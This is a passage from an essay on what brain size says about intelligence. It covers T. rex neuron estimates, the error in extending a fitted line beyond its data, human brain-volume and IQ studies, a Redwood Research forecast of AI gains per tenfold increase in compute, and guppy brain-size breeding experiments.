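Estimating how many neurons *T. rex* had from the size of its brain depends on which living animals supply the rule. Science News Explores' *Just how brainy was a T. rex?* explains that *T. rex* is related to both reptiles and birds, and that reptiles have far fewer neurons in a given volume of brain. Herculano-Houzel applied the neuron density of birds because theropods' ratio of brain to body mass seemed to her to follow the bird pattern. Caspar and his colleagues rejected that inference and used the rule for living reptiles.

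Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, reanalysed the case with data from more than 200 living species. An ordinary regression gave one line for birds and another for the other reptiles, where N is the number of neurons in the telencephalon and M is the brain mass in grams:

birds: log10(N) = 7.77 + 0.93 × log10(M)

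other reptiles: log10(N) = 7.25 + 0.80 × log10(M)

If the brain filled 31% of its cavity, *T. rex* had a brain of roughly 110 grams, and the line fitted to reptiles gives it about 771 million neurons. Putting other values into the same two equations shows how much each assumption matters.

| Share of the cavity filled | Brain mass | Neurons, reptile line | Neurons, bird line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 110 g | 0.8 billion | 4.7 billion |
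| 42% | 150 g | 1.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 100% | 360 g | 2.0 billion | 14 billion |

Assuming that the brain filled the whole cavity, instead of using the lower crocodilian value, multiplies the estimate by between 2.5 and 3. Using the bird line instead of the reptile line multiplies it by 6 or 7. The choice of group therefore affects the estimate most, as Gardner and colleagues also found when they compared the two original papers. Herculano-Houzel's own figure is well below the 14 billion in the table because she used a different line for birds. The choice of bird line matters because parrots and songbirds pack their neurons more densely than other birds do.

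The statistical method matters less, but it can still change the estimate by a factor of two. With the reptile rule and a brain filling 31% of its cavity, the equation from a regression that corrects for shared ancestry predicts 422 million neurons. This equation treats *T. rex* as an average member of the family tree. Gardner and colleagues prefer to use the animal's actual place in the tree, which moves the estimate off the line in the direction its relatives deviate and gives 378 million. In simulations with living species, this method was more accurate than the equation in about 97% of family trees. The figure fell to about 77% when extinction was heavy and many of the species to be predicted lay outside the range of the living ones.

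The last conversion, from neurons to behaviour, has the least data behind it. According to Discover Magazine, the 2023 paper suggested that *T. rex* could perhaps use tools and teach its young. Caspar and colleagues replied that neuron count is too loosely related to ability to support such claims. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues added that larger animals have more neurons anyway. By their calculation, body mass explains about 80% of the variation in telencephalic neuron counts among mammals, 60% among birds and 90% among primates. An animal as large as *T. rex* might therefore have many neurons without being especially clever.

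That argument is weaker than the percentages make it look. A correlation between body mass and neurons doesn't show that the extra neurons control the body, because larger animals could also be more intelligent. The relation also differs between groups. A crow has far more neurons than a lizard of the same weight, and Caspar and colleagues concede that the relation for dinosaurs is unknown.

Their 2025 paper replied to Jensen and colleagues, who had criticised their earlier work. According to the paper, Jensen and colleagues relied on the endothermic brain hypothesis. Warm-blooded animals with a fast metabolism need much more food than cold-blooded ones, and the hypothesis holds that this need favoured brains with larger forebrains and denser neurons, which could plan a search for food by simulating the options. If *T. rex* was warm-blooded, a cold-blooded crocodile would be a poor guide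 to its brain.

Caspar and colleagues responded with fossil evidence. Several lines of evidence suggest that theropods were already warm-blooded in the Triassic, yet some of their lineages still had small brains with an ancestral shape about 150 million years later. Most other groups that were probably warm-blooded, including plesiosaurs and ichthyosaurs, show no marked increase in brain size either. Some cold-blooded fish also have densely packed neurons. The fossil evidence for warm blood is open to dispute, but if it is roughly right, we can't use metabolism to decide which line to use.

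Caspar and colleagues list much that the two teams agree on. Both doubt that anyone can work out a dinosaur's neuron density from its relative brain size, or say accurately how much of the skull cavity the brain filled in most dinosaurs. Both consider the resulting neuron counts unsuitable for inferring how these animals thought. The teams differ more over living animals. Jensen and colleagues regard forebrain neuron count as the best neural predictor of ability, while Caspar and colleagues think it is too early to say, because they knew of only one study, Sol's, that combined measured neuron counts with a correction for shared ancestry. After the new count for the minke whale, Caspar and colleagues also withdrew their argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people but are no cleverer.

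However this dispute ends, *T. rex* can't help to establish a scaling curve, because, as with the minke whale, nobody has measured its ability.

### The error of an extended line

Statisticians have a standard formula for how far a new observation is likely to fall from a fitted straight line. If x0 is the new animal's position on the horizontal axis, the variance of the prediction error is

s² × (1 + 1/n + (x0 − mean)² / Sxx)

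Here n is the number of points used in the fit, and "mean" is their average position on the horizontal axis. Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average, so it is large when the data cover a wide range. s² measures the scatter of the points around the line and equals the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − 2.

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the new animal's own scatter around the line, which would remain even if the line were known exactly. The term 1/n covers the uncertainty in the line's height. The last term covers the uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further the line is extended.

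Suppose five invented species have brains of 1, 3.2, 10, 32 and 100 grams and test scores of 21, 28, 40, 52 and 59. If x is the logarithm of brain mass, its values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with a mean of 1 and an Sxx of 2.5. The best line is y = 20 + 20x. The scores differ from the line by 1, −2, 0, 2 and −1, so s² is 10/3, or 3.33.

For a new species with a 10-gram brain, x0 equals the mean, so the last term is zero. The variance is 3.33 × 1.2 = 4, and the standard error is its square root, 2 points. For a 10-kilogram brain, x0 is 4 and the last term is 9/2.5 = 3.6. The variance is 3.33 × 4.8 = 16, and the standard error is 4 points. With so few data points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the prediction.

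| Brain mass | Predicted score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 40 | 2.0 | 34–46 |
| 100 g | 60 | 2.3 | 53–67 |
| 1 kg | 80 | 3.1 | 70–90 |
| 10 kg | 100 | 4.0 | 87–113 |

The last brain is a hundred times as heavy as any in the data, yet its interval is only twice as wide as the one in the middle of the range. That is far too narrow, because the formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line at every size. The S-shaped curve y = 80/(1 + e^(−1.08(x − 1))), which never rises above 80, passes closer to the five points than the line does. At 10 kilograms the curve gives 77, well outside the interval.

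Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. With fifty species spread over the same five brain masses, and the same amount of scatter, the interval at 10 kilograms would shrink to 96–104, even though the data would still include no brain heavier than 100 grams.

The formula also assumes that the new animal belongs to the same population as the animals used to fit the line. For *T. rex*, the ordinary regression with the reptile rule gives a 95% interval of about 240 million to 2.5 billion neurons. This tenfold range still excludes the 4.7 billion that the bird line gives for the same brain. When Gardner and colleagues took account of the animal's place in the family tree, the interval ran from about 100 million to 1.3 billion. It was wider on a logarithmic scale because *T. rex* sits on a long branch of its own and had a lot of time to diverge from its relatives. Both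 intervals depend on the reptile rule, and neither includes the chance that this rule is the wrong one. A forecaster who extends a line from primates to a machine faces the same choice of group and has no family tree to guide it.

We can use living animals to check how large this error can be. A line fitted only to reptiles, extended to a brain of the macaw's mass, gives about 200 million neurons in the telencephalon. The bird line gives nearly a billion, and a macaw probably has more than that, because parrots' neurons are unusually densely packed.

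## Brain volume and test scores among people

Comparing people avoids the need to choose between trend lines for different animal groups, such as birds and reptiles. Everyone belongs to one species, so their brains are much more alike in design than a crow's and an ape's, and they can all take the same tests. These tests are also better than the ones used on animals. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that a single general factor, known as g, accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. People's rankings are also fairly stable, since scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. However, human brains are all nearly the same size, so the data cover only a very small part of the range found across species.

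### From 0.51 to about 0.24

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In 1991, the first study to compare brain volume with IQ in healthy people using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51 among 20 men and 0.33 among 20 women. Most larger studies found weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) compares three earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and adds a new one.

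| Year of meta-analysis | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| 2017 | 1,758 | 0.31 |
| 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.24 |

The 2017 team got a higher figure than the 2015 team from data that the 2015 team had already collected. It used about a fifth of the samples, all of them healthy people, and adjusted for samples whose members were unusually alike. To see how much such choices matter, Pietschnig and his co-authors ran their own analysis in up to 432 defensible ways. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of them were no higher than 0.26. (Their abstract counts 86 studies, but their methods section counts 86 older studies and 57 new ones.)

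Researchers also tend to publish strong results and leave weak ones unpublished. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) reports that published correlations in the 2015 data averaged 0.30 and unpublished ones 0.17. Nave and colleagues avoided this problem by registering their analysis in advance and using one large sample from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British adults. They found a correlation of 0.19 among 13,608 people with brain scans. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used a later release of data from the same project and found a correlation of 0.276.

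Most of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Nave's team used a single test of 13 reasoning questions with a two-minute limit. When people took it more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, so each score contains a lot of luck, which weakens its correlation with anything else. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which raises 0.19 to 0.25 if the reliability is 0.60. Cox's team instead estimated g from four tests, using a method that separates what the tests share from the errors specific to each.

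The two teams also used different controls. Nave's team adjusted for height and genetic ancestry as well as age and sex, while Cox's team adjusted its main estimate only for age, sex and head position in the scanner. Without the ancestry controls, Nave's corrected figure rises to as much as 0.27, almost the same as Cox's.

### What a correlation of this size means

If the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.24, a person whose brain is one standard deviation (SD) larger than average has an expected IQ 0.24 SD above average, or 3.6 points. The square of the correlation is about 0.06, so brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ. Knowing someone's brain volume reduces the SD of their likely scores only from 15 points to 14.6. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ about 58% of the time. When two people's IQs differ by 15 points,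 the difference in their brain volumes accounts for about 0.9 points of that gap on average.

Brain volume is therefore nearly useless for picking out clever people. But IQ can rise steeply with brain volume even when the correlation between them is weak. If everyone's brain had almost the same volume, volume would explain almost none of the variation in IQ, however strong its effect. A gain of 3.6 points for about 10% more brain volume is fairly steep.

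### Does extra volume raise the scores?

Children from richer homes may grow larger brains and also attend better schools. When Nave's team controlled for ancestry to check for this kind of confounding, the correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.19. It was also 0.19 when they replaced the ancestry controls with place of birth and a measure of local poverty, though these are crude measures of childhood circumstances.

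Comparing siblings is a stricter test, because they share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, tested whether the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher score. In a sample of 1,022 people, the correlation within families was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. In another sample of 2,698 people, using head circumference instead, it was 0.19. Earlier sibling studies had found no such correlation, but they had fewer than 100 participants. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.14, so those studies could easily have missed a correlation of this size.

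Comparing siblings also rules out choice of partner as the explanation. If clever people tended to marry people with large brains, genes for both traits would end up in the same families even if neither trait affected the other. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who inherits a gene for a larger brain is no more likely to inherit an unrelated gene for a higher IQ. If choice of partner explained the correlation, the correlation would disappear among siblings, but it persists.

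Genetic studies test the direction of the effect. If a larger brain makes people more intelligent, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence. A variant that raises intelligence might not enlarge the brain, because it could act in another way, such as by changing how synapses adjust during learning. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern. All 24 leading variants for brain volume shifted intelligence in the same direction as brain volume, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Of the 243 leading variants for intelligence, only 62% shifted both traits in the same direction. Lee's team found a similar asymmetry between skull volume and years of education.

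Jansen's team also estimated effects in both directions and got 0.154 for volume on intelligence and 0.139 for intelligence on volume. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* also reports effects in both directions for the surface area of the cortex, 0.31 for intelligence on area and 0.13 for area on intelligence. These results are hard to interpret as causal, because there is no obvious way for intelligence to enlarge a brain except through extra schooling or mental exercise. The method also assumes that a genetic variant for one trait affects the other only through the first. A gene that helps neurons both to multiply and to work well would break that assumption. If such genes explain the apparent effect of intelligence on brain size, they may also inflate the estimated effect of brain size on intelligence.

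In a review, Lee and Morris (2025) conclude that the association between brain volume and test scores is probably causal. They caution that the pattern in the 24 variants weakens when larger studies add more variants, and that the actual cause may be something correlated with volume, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. In that case, forecasters should not assume that greater volume alone would raise intelligence much, since enlarging a brain without increasing the actual cause might have very little effect.

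Ageing is another possible confounder, since brains shrink and scores on many tests fall as people get older. Both UK Biobank analyses adjusted for age, but some people of the same age have declined more than others. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* (Sandu, Waiter and colleagues, 2022) used scores from age 11 for 238 people in Aberdeen whose brains were scanned at 60 to 66. Brain volume correlated at 0.16 with the childhood scores and 0.10 with recent ones, whereas the recent scores should show the stronger correlation if decline in later life produced it. The sample is small, but Cox's much larger one gave nearly the same correlation for middle-aged people (0.29) as for older people (0.31). Ageing may add something to the correlation but is unlikely to be the main cause.

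Poor nutrition in childhood could limit brain growth and also impair learning. Comparing siblings controls for the family's usual diet, but not for a shortage or illness that affected only one child. Neither UK Biobank analysis controlled for childhood diet directly, although Nave's team did control for height, which partly reflects it. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that genes for a larger head in infancy were associated with better test scores, but found no such evidence for genes for birth weight or length. A child's diet doesn't change the child's genes, so undernourishment can't easily explain that result. Undernourishment may still account for part of the observed correlation between brain volume and test scores, but none of these studies measured how much.

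The comparison between men and women is harder to reconcile with a simple effect of volume. Men's brains are about 1.41 SD larger than women's. If the slope from Cox's analysis applied to this difference, men would score about 6 IQ points higher on average. The table shows what Sandu's team found in three groups, with scores converted to an IQ-like scale.

| Group | Men's extra brain volume | Men's average score minus women's |
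|---|---|---|
| Mysore, India, aged 20–22 | 13% | −2.9 |
| Aberdeen, aged 60–66 | 12% | −3.7 |
| UK Biobank, aged 45–79 | 11% | +2.1 |

The first two differences in scores are not statistically significant, and Cox's team describes the general finding as little or no difference in average intelligence. Yet within each sex, people with larger brains tend to score higher, so something else must offset the difference in volume between men and women. Nave's team suggests that other features of the brain offset it, such as women's thicker cortex. Part of men's extra volume may also be related to their larger bodies, since larger animals tend to have larger brains.

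So brain volume can increase by more than 10% with no reliable gain in scores, depending on what else changes with it. This is consistent with the sibling and genetic evidence, which concerns differences within each sex or takes sex into account. But a forecaster who estimated the slope from the difference between men and women would get roughly zero, and the correlation doesn't show which kind of enlargement a bigger computer resembles.

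### Six standard deviations per tenfold increase

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses how much more capable AI systems would become with each tenfold increase in effective compute. A footnote uses the correlation to predict the IQ of an average person given ten times the brain volume. It assumes that one SD of brain volume is a 12% increase and goes with 0.3 SD of IQ. Twenty successive 12% increases multiply volume by about ten, so the predicted gain is 20 × 0.3 = 6 SD. That would give an IQ of about 190, which roughly one person in a billion would reach if IQ were normally distributed.

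Applying this to AI requires an assumption about how much compute a larger brain corresponds to. The figure of 6 SD is based on the assumption that compute is proportional to brain volume. But a larger brain may have more synapses per cubic centimetre, because each neuron has more neurons to connect to. If the number of synapses increases with the square of volume, a brain 12% larger has 25% more of them. A tenfold increase in compute then corresponds to only 3.2 times the volume, and the gain falls to 3 SD.

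The post also considers a case halfway between these two, in which a 12% larger brain has 19% more synapses. It gives the result as 5 SD, but its assumptions imply about 4, because thirteen or fourteen increases of 19% multiply synapses about tenfold.

Another reason for a lower figure is that developers usually train larger networks on more data. If ten times the brain volume corresponds to ten times the parameters trained on ten times the data, it corresponds to a hundred times the compute. Ten times the compute would then bring half the gain, or 3 SD. Redwood treats this and the synapse argument as separate possibilities. If both held in full, compute would grow with the fourth power of volume, and ten times the compute would bring a gain of 1.5 SD.

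The author makes a smaller adjustment for the computation a mind uses while it thinks. A brain ten times as large uses ten times as much, but a model with ten times the training compute needs only about three times as much to run. The adjusted estimate is 4 to 5 SD. Even that may be too high, because ageing and harmful mutations could each shrink the brain and also impair it in other ways. It could also be too low, because a larger AI model usually gets more data and may gain more as a result, whereas a person with a larger brain gets no more experience than anyone else.

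Redwood gives the brain comparison little weight. Its main estimate, about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute, is based mostly on how AI models have done in exams and contests. The brain figures raise that estimate only somewhat.

The post's inputs can also be improved. A correlation of 0.2 is a better guess at the effect of volume itself, because it is closer to what Lee's team found among siblings. With the post's other assumptions, it lowers the forecast gain from 6 SDs of IQ to 4. But 12% looks too high for the SD of brain volume. The SD is 9.5% of the average in Cox's data, which combines men and women, and about 8% within each sex in Sandu's. If brains vary less, a tenfold increase in volume equals more SDs, which raises the forecast. The table shows the forecast gain, in SDs of IQ, for ten times the brain volume.

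| Correlation | SD of volume 12% | SD of volume 9.5% | SD of volume 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 9.0 |

Both UK Biobank teams adjust their correlations for sex, so those correlations belong with the 8% column. Nave's team also reports that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain tissue went with a test score 0.17 SD higher, a slope that doesn't depend on an estimate of the SD of volume. The average volume in UK Biobank is about 1,170 cubic centimetres, so this slope gives 4.6 SD for a tenfold increase, or nearly 6 SD after correction for the unreliable test. Redwood's starting figure is therefore a fair estimate of the slope among people, and the weak step is extending that slope to a brain ten times as large.

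### One slope, three curves

The twenty-step calculation assumes that each further 12% increase in brain volume adds another 0.3 SD, however large the brain already is. This implies a logarithmic curve, which the data do not require. Let V be a person's brain volume and V0 the average volume. The following curves all pass through the point for the average person and have the same slope there.

| Form | Gain in SDs of IQ | V/V0 = 0.71 | V/V0 = 1.41 | V/V0 = 2 | V/V0 = 10 |
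|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.65(V/V0 − 1) | −0.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 24 |
| Logarithmic | 2.65 × ln(V/V0) | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Levelling off | 2.65(1 − V0/V) | −1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The constant 2.65 is 0.3 divided by the natural logarithm of 1.12, so the logarithmic row reproduces Redwood's figure. Ten times the brain volume adds 36 IQ points on the curve that levels off, 92 on the logarithmic curve and about 360 on the straight line. The straight-line figure has little meaning, because it equals 24 SD and nobody is close to that far above average. On the curve that levels off, no increase in volume could add more than 2.65 SD, or 40 points.

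If an SD is 12%, the columns for 0.71 and 1.41 mark brains 3 SD below and above the average. About 99.7% of people fall between them, and the largest of these brains has only twice the volume of the smallest, a difference of 0.3 orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic axis, a brain of ten times the average volume is nearly seven times as far from the average as the upper end of this range.

Within the range, the curves are hard to tell apart. For a brain 3 SD above average, they predict gains of 11, 14 and 16 IQ points. About one person in 740 has a brain that large, so a sample of 13,608 should include about 18 such people. The average IQ of 18 people has a standard error of about 3.4 points, larger than the gap between neighbouring curves. A regression on the whole sample would be more sensitive and might detect a slight bend, but a small change in how the test makers space the scores could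 create or remove a bend of this size.

Nave's team found that the relation between volume and scores seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with very large or very small brains. The weaker relation at the top might be an early sign of levelling off, but the one at the bottom doesn't fit any of the three curves. Few people have such extreme volumes, and unusual brain size can also result from a medical condition, in which case extra volume doesn't add resources in the ordinary way.

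Larger samples of people would barely extend the range of brain volumes, so choosing between 2.4, 6 and 24 SD requires other evidence.

### Large differences in ability, small differences in size

Developers of neural networks usually have to multiply the number of parameters or the amount of data to get each further improvement of a given size. If brains scale the same way, people whose brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two should be almost equally capable. Yet some people make discoveries in mathematics while others struggle with simple arithmetic.

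Much of the puzzle goes away if most differences in intelligence between people have little to do with brain size. Brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ, which leaves most of it to other causes. Genes account for about half the variation, according to the review by Deary and colleagues, and many of them may affect how well the brain works rather than how large it is. Everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations, which might make signals between neurons noisier or connections less precise. People may also differ in how readily their synapses change with experience, much as two networks of equal size can learn at different rates. They also learn from different experiences, since a child who enjoys numbers will practise with them far more than one who doesn't.

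If harmful mutations are the main cause, a person with very few of them might be far more capable than anyone alive, with a brain of ordinary volume. A forecaster who judged what a computer could do by matching its computing power to the average human brain would then underestimate it, because the average brain is somewhat impaired by mutations.

Small differences in underlying ability may also produce large differences in what people can achieve. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. Someone who makes a mistake on 1% of steps will finish correctly 37% of the time, and someone who makes a mistake on 2% will finish correctly 13% of the time. With 500 steps the figures are 0.7% and 0.004%, so the first person succeeds about 160 times as often. Slow improvement in the error rate can therefore produce fast improvement on long tasks, and a curve for one would predict the other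 poorly.

People may also overestimate how much they differ. Test makers leave out tasks that almost everyone can do, such as recognising a face, following a conversation or crossing a crowded room, as well as problems that nobody can solve. They keep a narrow range of tasks on which people differ. On a scale that covered mice as well as people, an SD of human IQ might be a very small distance, and a gain of 6 SDs for a tenfold increase in volume would then be smaller than it sounds.

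The first of these answers can't be the whole explanation, because even the part of the variation in scores that goes with volume implies a steep slope. A gain of 4 to 6 SD per tenfold increase in volume is several times Redwood's main estimate for AI, and counting a tenfold increase in volume as a hundredfold increase in compute only halves it. If an SD of IQ is a small distance, it should also be small for AI models that take the same tests. The remaining gap could mean that brains make better use of extra size than current networks do. Or volume might partly be a marker of a healthy, well-built brain, in which case the slope among people overstates what size alone would add. Controlling for height and ancestry can't separate these two explanations. Comparing siblings can't either, because one sibling may have inherited fewer harmful mutations as well as a larger brain.

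## Guppies bred for larger brains

A breeding experiment deliberately creates differences in brain size, while comparisons of species or people rely on differences that already exist. Starting in 2011, the biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues in Sweden bred guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad, for larger or smaller brains, then tested whether the larger-brained fish learned better.

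### The breeding scheme

In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) describe breeding guppies for larger and smaller brains, starting with three separate groups of 75 pairs. Nobody can weigh a living fish's brain, so each pair first produced at least two clutches. The researchers then killed the parents, weighed their brains, and calculated how far each brain was above or below the weight expected for the fish's body length. They added the two parents' figures to get a score for each pair. In each group, the offspring of the 15 highest-scoring pairs founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the 15 lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained line. Selection continued the same way in all six lines, and full siblings never mated.

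Brain size responded quickly to selection. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) reports that after two generations, large-brained females had brains 9.0% heavier than small-brained females, and the gap among males was 7.7%. After three generations the gaps were 10.3% and 7.8%. Body size hardly changed, so the fish differed in absolute as well as relative brain size. The paper gives the selected share as a quarter of the pairs instead of a fifth.

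Both the percentages and the tests compare the large-brained lines with the small-brained lines, not with unselected guppies. A better score for the large-brained fish could therefore mean that a larger brain helps, that a smaller one hurts, or both.

In a small population some genes become common by chance, and that alone could make a single pair of lines differ in learning ability. Three replicate pairs reduce this risk, but chance would still favour the large-brained line in all three one time in eight. Testing more fish from the same six lines doesn't change those odds.

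### More neurons, same proportions

In *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015) found that among adult male mice of similar age, those with larger brains didn't have more neurons.

Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number*, counted neurons in 53 female guppies from the fifth generation of selection. The average brain weighed 4.8 milligrams and held 4.3 million neurons. Large-brained females had brains 15.4% heavier than those of small-brained females, with 11.9% more neurons. Neuron density didn't differ significantly between the lines, and earlier work had found that 11 major brain regions took up the same share of the brain in both.

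The brains of the large-brained guppies are roughly scaled-up versions of those of the small-brained guppies. No comparison between species comes this close to increasing brain size while keeping the design the same, although nobody has compared the wiring of the two groups' brains.

### Number cards and a maze

The first learning test required guppies to tell two symbols from four. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers placed a card with two symbols on one side of a fish's tank and a card with four on the other, and put food only on the side with the number the fish was being trained to choose. After training, they showed the cards without food and noted which side the fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose the trained number more often than small-brained females did (p = 0.006). According to Scientific American's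 *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost*, 48 guppies took the tests, and males from the large-brained and small-brained lines scored about the same.

Kotrschal's team suspected that food was the wrong reward for males, because a male guppy's reproductive success depends mostly on access to females, whereas a female's depends mostly on food. So the team built a maze one metre long, with two dead ends and a receptive female at the far end, and ran 36 males through it once a day for 14 days. Over the last three days, large-brained males took 47 seconds on average and small-brained males took 86. Neither group was close to its physical limit, since a male could swim the shortest route in about 8 seconds.

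The evidence that large-brained males learned faster is weaker than their final times suggest. They were somewhat slower on the first day, though not significantly, which makes their improvement look steeper. Without the first day, the p-value for the difference in improvement rises from 0.016 to 0.064. The team also designed this test after the first one showed no effect in males. They had a good biological reason for changing the reward, but a second test gave them another chance to find an effect.

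### Survival among predators

Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) ran a much larger test in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. They built six artificial streams, put 800 guppies in each, and let the fish settle for six weeks. They then added one pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week for about three months. The table gives the estimated share of fish still alive at the end.

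| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

The difference is statistically significant among females but not among males. Large-brained males in these lines are more colourful, and Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that predators saw them more easily, which cancelled any benefit of a larger brain. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. They could have tested it by comparing large-brained and small-brained males with matching colours.

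Survival is also only an indirect measure of intelligence. To find out what the surviving females did differently, van der Bijl and colleagues showed 336 guppies a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is risky. Large-brained females made fewer and shorter inspections than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference among males. Van der Bijl and colleagues propose that large-brained females may need less time to judge the danger. But the experiment recorded how long the fish inspected the lure, not how well they judged the danger, so large-brained females may just be less inclined to look.

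### Ten reversals

In reversal learning, an animal learns that one of two options brings food, and the experimenter then switches the reward to the other. In a 2018 experiment, Buechel and colleagues found that large-brained guppies adjusted better to a reversal but were no better at learning the first association.

Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, made the task harder by reversing the reward ten times. They trained 96 females, half from each kind of line, to push aside a red or a yellow disc to find food. After 30 trials over five days and a two-day break, the food moved to the other colour. An animal that grasps the general rule that the reward moves from time to time should switch faster with each reversal.

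Both groups got worse over successive reversals, at about the same rate (p = 0.68 for the difference). On the last day of the final reversal, large-brained fish chose correctly 68% of the time and small-brained fish 63%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Boussard and colleagues report two advantages for the large-brained fish. In nine of the ten reversals, these fish made more errors on the first trial after the switch. A fish can't yet know that the food has moved, so choosing the old colour is a sign of remembering it. The large-brained fish also improved faster during each reversal, but largely because they started lower and both groups reached the same level by the fifth day. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the large-brained fish remembered better after two days, but doubtful evidence that they learned faster.

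### Healy and Rowe's objection

In *A critique of comparative studies of brain size* (2006), Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned what differences in whole-brain size between species mean. In *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain* (2013), they challenged the number test, arguing that large-brained females might have scored higher for reasons other than better learning. Kotrschal and colleagues set out the objections and answered each.

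Healy and Rowe suggested that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to link the symbols with food. Large-brained fish might also have been hungrier, since brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish were fed only during training and that all of them ate every day. In a separate experiment with 24 females, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they ate an unfamiliar food. These findings largely rule out the possibility that small-brained fish missed the training. They are weaker evidence against a difference in hunger, because two fish can eat the same ration and still differ in how eagerly they search for it.

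Another possibility was that large-brained females simply preferred four symbols to two. The researchers had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference (p = 0.192). They took this as a refutation, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. The two samples were the same size, and if the untrained large-brained fish leaned the same way as the trained ones, the two effects would be only about one standard error apart, a gap chance could easily produce. Comparing trained and untrained fish directly would have been a better test.

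Healy and Rowe also objected that the symbols changed size. During training, the symbols in the set of four were smaller than those in the set of two, but in the test all the symbols were the same size. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that this is a standard way to stop fish from choosing by size instead of number. They added that the change might make every fish do badly, but that it couldn't explain why one group did better.

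The remaining objection was that fish with a larger visual area in the brain might notice visual symbols more easily. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that this area takes up the same share of the brain in the large-brained and small-brained lines, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the same share of a larger brain is a larger area. A later study, cited by Marhounová and colleagues, found no difference in visual acuity between the lines.

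The maze test avoided several of these problems because it used no food or symbols. Once the males knew the route, the two groups left the starting compartment about equally quickly, which suggests similar motivation. Other trials found no difference in swimming speed. Healy and Rowe's objections therefore weaken the number test more than the overall case.

### What else changed in the fish

Selection acts on whole animals, and a gene that enlarges the brain may also affect other traits. Large-brained guppies have smaller guts and produce about 15% fewer offspring. Large-brained males are also more colourful, and *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* treats the link between brain size and colour as genetic.

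Temperament changed as well. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) found in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* that large-brained fish explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress. A calmer fish may learn more in a strange tank even if its brain is no better at learning. The two groups took about equally long to set off in the maze on the first day, which is evidence against this explanation for the maze results, but it could still explain the results of the other tests.

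A single gene may account for part of the change in brain size. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* links the difference between the lines to the activity of a gene best known for its role in blood vessel growth. If that gene also improved the brain's blood supply, the larger-brained fish might learn better for a reason other than their extra neurons.

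The studies of people left open whether a large brain is partly a marker of having few harmful mutations. Breeding experiments can have the same problem, because selecting for small brains might also select for damaged ones. However, the small-brained guppies don't look generally unhealthy. They had more offspring and larger guts than the large-brained fish, and they swam as fast. In a separate study of lifespan, nearly all the parents were still alive at one year, with no difference between the groups. These measures would not detect a mutation that harmed only the brain.

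All the guppy experiments also used descendants of the same six lines, so they can't count as independent confirmations. If the small-brained lines had picked up a gene for poor memory by chance, it could have lowered their scores across the tests.

### Other ways to change a brain

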